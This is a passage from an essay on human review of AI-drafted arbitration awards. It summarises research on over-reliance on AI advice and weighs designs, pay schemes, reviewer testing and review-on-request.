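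In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave suggestions with reasons, and a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. In the forcing designs, participants decided before they saw the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately, and one also showed a note when the AI was uncertain.

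| Picking out the right ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think recovered nearly half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions. But it hardly changed their overall accuracy, because it also seems to have made them reject good advice. For questions the AI got right, the averages imply that participants were correct about 72 per cent of the time under the ordinary designs and 67 per cent under the forcing designs, though chance could explain that difference. In the formula, c rose and f may have risen too. The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a 30-second wait.

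The participants were amateurs paid 2.50 dollars for a quarter of an hour. People who enjoy hard thinking gained more from the forcing designs, which is mildly encouraging for arbitrators. Participants also tended to give the lowest ratings for liking and trust to the designs that best helped them resist bad advice, so an institution that chose its platform based on arbitrators' preferences could easily pick the wrong one.

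Medical research gives mixed support for deciding before seeing the AI's advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial that gave doctors an AI's view as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. But when they had first answered correctly and the model then gave wrong advice with a source that seemed to support it, they kept their answer only 35 per cent of the time.

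Requiring the arbitrator to decide first also lets the institution use her initial answer to calculate a switching share. If a losing party later accuses her of delegating the decision, that answer is the best evidence she could have that the decision was her own. However, she has to read the exhibits on the main issue before the software can save her any time.

After she has read the draft, the platform could also prompt her to name the exhibit that most helps the losing side and explain why it doesn't change the result. In the construction dispute, she might then look at the diary page that the draft left out. The platform must not suggest an answer, because she would then be relying on the software to check its own work.

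### Warnings and explanations

Wisconsin's Supreme Court allows judges to use machine risk scores only if the scores come with written warnings about their limitations. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested such warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended.

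The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and how confident they felt, but not whether they would grant bail. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions were not very accurate made almost no difference. People followed the machine's advice clearly less only when the researchers combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, according to the summary in Max Planck Law's *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. Even this made things worse, because people turned away from the advice more when it was closer to the truth.

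Legal professionals may already know that algorithms are fallible. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. Respondents expressed doubts about AI, but when forecasting whether someone would reoffend, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from their peers or an experienced judge. If a provider met Article 14's awareness requirement by putting a warning on the first page of each draft, the warning would probably change arbitrators' opinions of the tool more than it changed their awards.

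Explanations may help more, because an arbitrator can't test a bare figure, but a fluent explanation can also persuade her of something false. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that marked up the medical images did not significantly reduce this loss. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

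Links from a draft award to the exhibits ought to make checking easy, but the study of 46 physicians suggests that they come at a price. When the doctors had started with a wrong answer and the model was right, a supporting source raised the share who switched from 34 to 77 per cent. When they had started with the right answer and the model was wrong, it cut the share who held firm from 92 to 35 per cent. So a supporting source added 43 percentage points of good switching and 57 of bad switching. If p is the model's share of correct answers among such disagreements, supporting sources help on balance when

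0.43p > 0.57(1 − p), that is, when p is above 57 per cent.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of citations, because the participants themselves judged which sources supported the answer, and wrong answers with a convincing source may be harder to spot anyway. An institution could also have the software link to the evidence against its conclusion, although it can't link to a page it missed.

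### Time and pay

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on pathologists, participants gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. They relied on the AI more under time pressure, and more experienced participants relied on it less, so experience and a reasonable deadline probably both help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case review becomes rubber-stamping when the number of cases handled is the priority, and recommends that overriding the AI never harm a reviewer's career.

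A minimum review time is easy to impose, but arbitrators can easily evade it. If a platform required one minute per page, an arbitrator with a 300-page file would have to keep it open for five hours, but she could spend that time on something else. The rule is more useful for flagging awards signed too quickly. If she signs twelve minutes after the exhibits arrive, the institution knows she hasn't read them and can hold the award back.

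The fee matters at least as much. Suppose it is a flat 1,500 dollars, and signing a draft takes two hours while reversing it takes eight. She earns 750 dollars an hour if she signs and 187.50 if she reverses. A bonus for each reversal would create the opposite problem by rewarding her for reversing good drafts. Paying the same hourly rate whatever she decides, up to a limit that allows for a complete rewrite, removes most of the bias. It also makes the price less predictable, which is a drawback in a dispute over 20,000 dollars. Researchers do not appear to have compared these pay schemes among people who review machine drafts, so the argument for hourly pay rests on general reasoning about incentives.

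### Testing the reviewers

To measure c, an institution has to know which drafts are wrong, and the simplest way is to put errors in some of them deliberately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the machine is known to have erred, and the same cases could serve as tests. At its own expense, the institution would take an old file, change the names, have somebody put an error in the draft, and send it to an arbitrator among her ordinary work.

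Testing arbitrators on old files keeps planted errors out of real awards. The errors should resemble those the software makes, such as ignoring a page of evidence, because catching an arithmetic error proves very little. Some tests should also contain sound drafts that look surprising, so that the institution can measure how often an arbitrator spoils a good draft. Without them, an arbitrator who reversed every draft would get a perfect score.

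A few tests are not enough to judge an individual arbitrator. If she catches 5 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 per cent. A panel of 17 arbitrators with 12 tests each would produce 204 results, and if the panel caught a quarter of the errors, its true rate would probably be between 19 and 31 per cent. That is precise enough for an institution to judge whether its review works, but not to decide which reviewers to drop.

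Another method is a blind second decision, in which a different arbitrator decides a sample of real cases from the original papers without seeing the draft or the first arbitrator's answer. This can reveal mistakes that nobody would have thought to plant, but it needs a large sample. If the true rate of disagreement were 5.8 per cent, the two arbitrators would still agree in all of 50 sampled cases about 5 per cent of the time (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 cases without a disagreement.

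Some disagreement is normal, so the institution also needs to know how often two unaided arbitrators differ on similar files. If they differ in 15 cases out of 100, and blind decisions differ from the reviewed awards at the same rate, the machine has probably not made the awards less reliable. The second decision should come before the first arbitrator issues her award, so that she can still correct a mistake. If the second arbitrator is paid the same 1,500-dollar fee, checking one case in ten would add 150 dollars to the average cost of a case.

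Published override rates are cheaper but give parties much less information. In the illustration with an 8 per cent error rate, the reviewer changes 20 wrong drafts and about 9 right ones, an override rate of 2.9 per cent. At the same rate, a reviewer who changed only wrong drafts would leave 5.1 per cent of awards wrong, and one who changed only right drafts would leave 10.9 per cent wrong. An institution should publish the rate beside the results of its planted errors and blind decisions. It shouldn't set arbitrators a target rate, because they could meet it by changing drafts at random.

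### Does human review excuse bad tools?

Green (2021) makes two objections to laws that rely on human oversight of government algorithms. People can't do the overseeing that these laws expect, and the promise of oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable without fixing them. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility, and the blame for a bad decision falls on the front-line employee who failed to catch it. In 2025, Green repeated one practical reason why people can't do this overseeing, that they have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

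He wants the burden of proof reversed. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and decide whether to approve it.

Much of this applies to arbitration. A drafting tool with an 8 per cent error rate would be hard to sell on its own, but a promise that a human arbitrator reviews every draft sounds reassuring even if the review lowers the rate only to 6.9 per cent. Accountability is worse in arbitration than in the government offices Green describes, because a clerk there may answer to somebody, while parties to the AAA's AI-led arbitrations agree not to hold either the arbitrator or the institution liable.

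*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites an experiment by Green and Chen that supports his first objection. In it, a risk score did not improve people's pretrial decisions, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. But the evidence is mixed. The students who reviewed debt cases did better with an assistant that split the task into small questions with linked evidence, so how well oversight works seems to depend heavily on the design of the work.

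*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, control over her own conduct, and suitable intentions. An arbitrator who may rewrite the whole draft has the power, but she has the understanding only if she reads the exhibits. If she is tired and on her ninth file of the week, she may lack the self-control, and a flat fee gives her a reason to finish quickly rather than review the case carefully. Institutions can improve all four conditions, so a reviewer's failure under present conditions doesn't prove that review can't work.

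Green asks institutions to prove that the human reviewer helps before they rely on her. Nothing in arbitration law prevents this. Some arbitration laws require a human to make the award, but Green doesn't propose abolishing the reviewer. His remedy of democratic approval fits a private institution less well. The parties' consent could replace it, but only if they can see the error rates before they agree.

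### Reviewing every draft or only those a party challenges

An institution could instead let the machine's decision stand unless a party asks for a human one. Its arbitrators would then spend their time on a few contested cases rather than a little on every case. Whether this produces fewer errors depends mostly on how many wronged parties ask for a human decision.

Suppose again, for illustration, that 8 per cent of the machine's decisions are wrong. When a party asks for review, an arbitrator decides the case afresh and is right 90 per cent of the time. One in ten parties who rightly lost also asks for review.

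| Wronged parties who ask | Cases a human decides | Decisions wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| 60% | 14.0% | 4.6% |

When 30 per cent ask, the result is about as accurate as a hurried look at every draft, and the arbitrators study only 116 cases in 1,000. When 60 per cent ask, it is clearly more accurate. When 10 per cent ask, the arbitrators correct too few errors to make up for their own mistakes. Reviewers would also stay more alert under this system, because more of the decisions they see would be wrong. In the middle row, 24 of the 116 contested decisions are wrong, about one in five, compared with fewer than one in twelve when they see everything.

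Green objects that review on request puts the burden on the person the decision harmed. People who are ill, busy or poor at writing are less likely to ask for a review than a construction firm with a lawyer. The average error rate could therefore fall while the remaining mistakes were concentrated among the people least able to complain. An institution that reviews every draft at least treats everyone equally, even if each review is hurried.

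Review on request works only if asking is free, requires no reasons and stops the machine's decision from taking effect in the meantime. The notice should list the evidence the software relied on, so that a party can see what is missing. In a fresh look, a person who hasn't seen the machine's result decides from the original papers, can ask for more documents, and has full power to reach a different outcome. If she starts from the machine's decision and looks for mistakes, she is reviewing a draft, with the anchoring that involves. Two-stage consumer ombudsman schemes already work roughly this way, except that a person makes the first recommendation.

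Responsibility is also clearer when a machine decides alone. The institution can't blame a careless arbitrator for the mistakes, so it has more reason to test the software. It should then accept some of the cost, for instance by refunding the fee whenever a fresh decision reverses the machine's. When an arbitrator signs every draft, she seems responsible for errors she had little chance to find on a fixed fee and a short deadline.

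When nobody can appeal an award, a person should decide every case, and should do so before reading the tool's draft. Parties can't ask for review of a mistake they discover only after the award is final. Review on request suits small consumer complaints better, especially if the consumer can reject the outcome and go to court. An institution that reviews cases only on request should also have arbitrators decide a random sample of the cases in which nobody asked, because it can't otherwise learn how many wronged people didn't ask for review.
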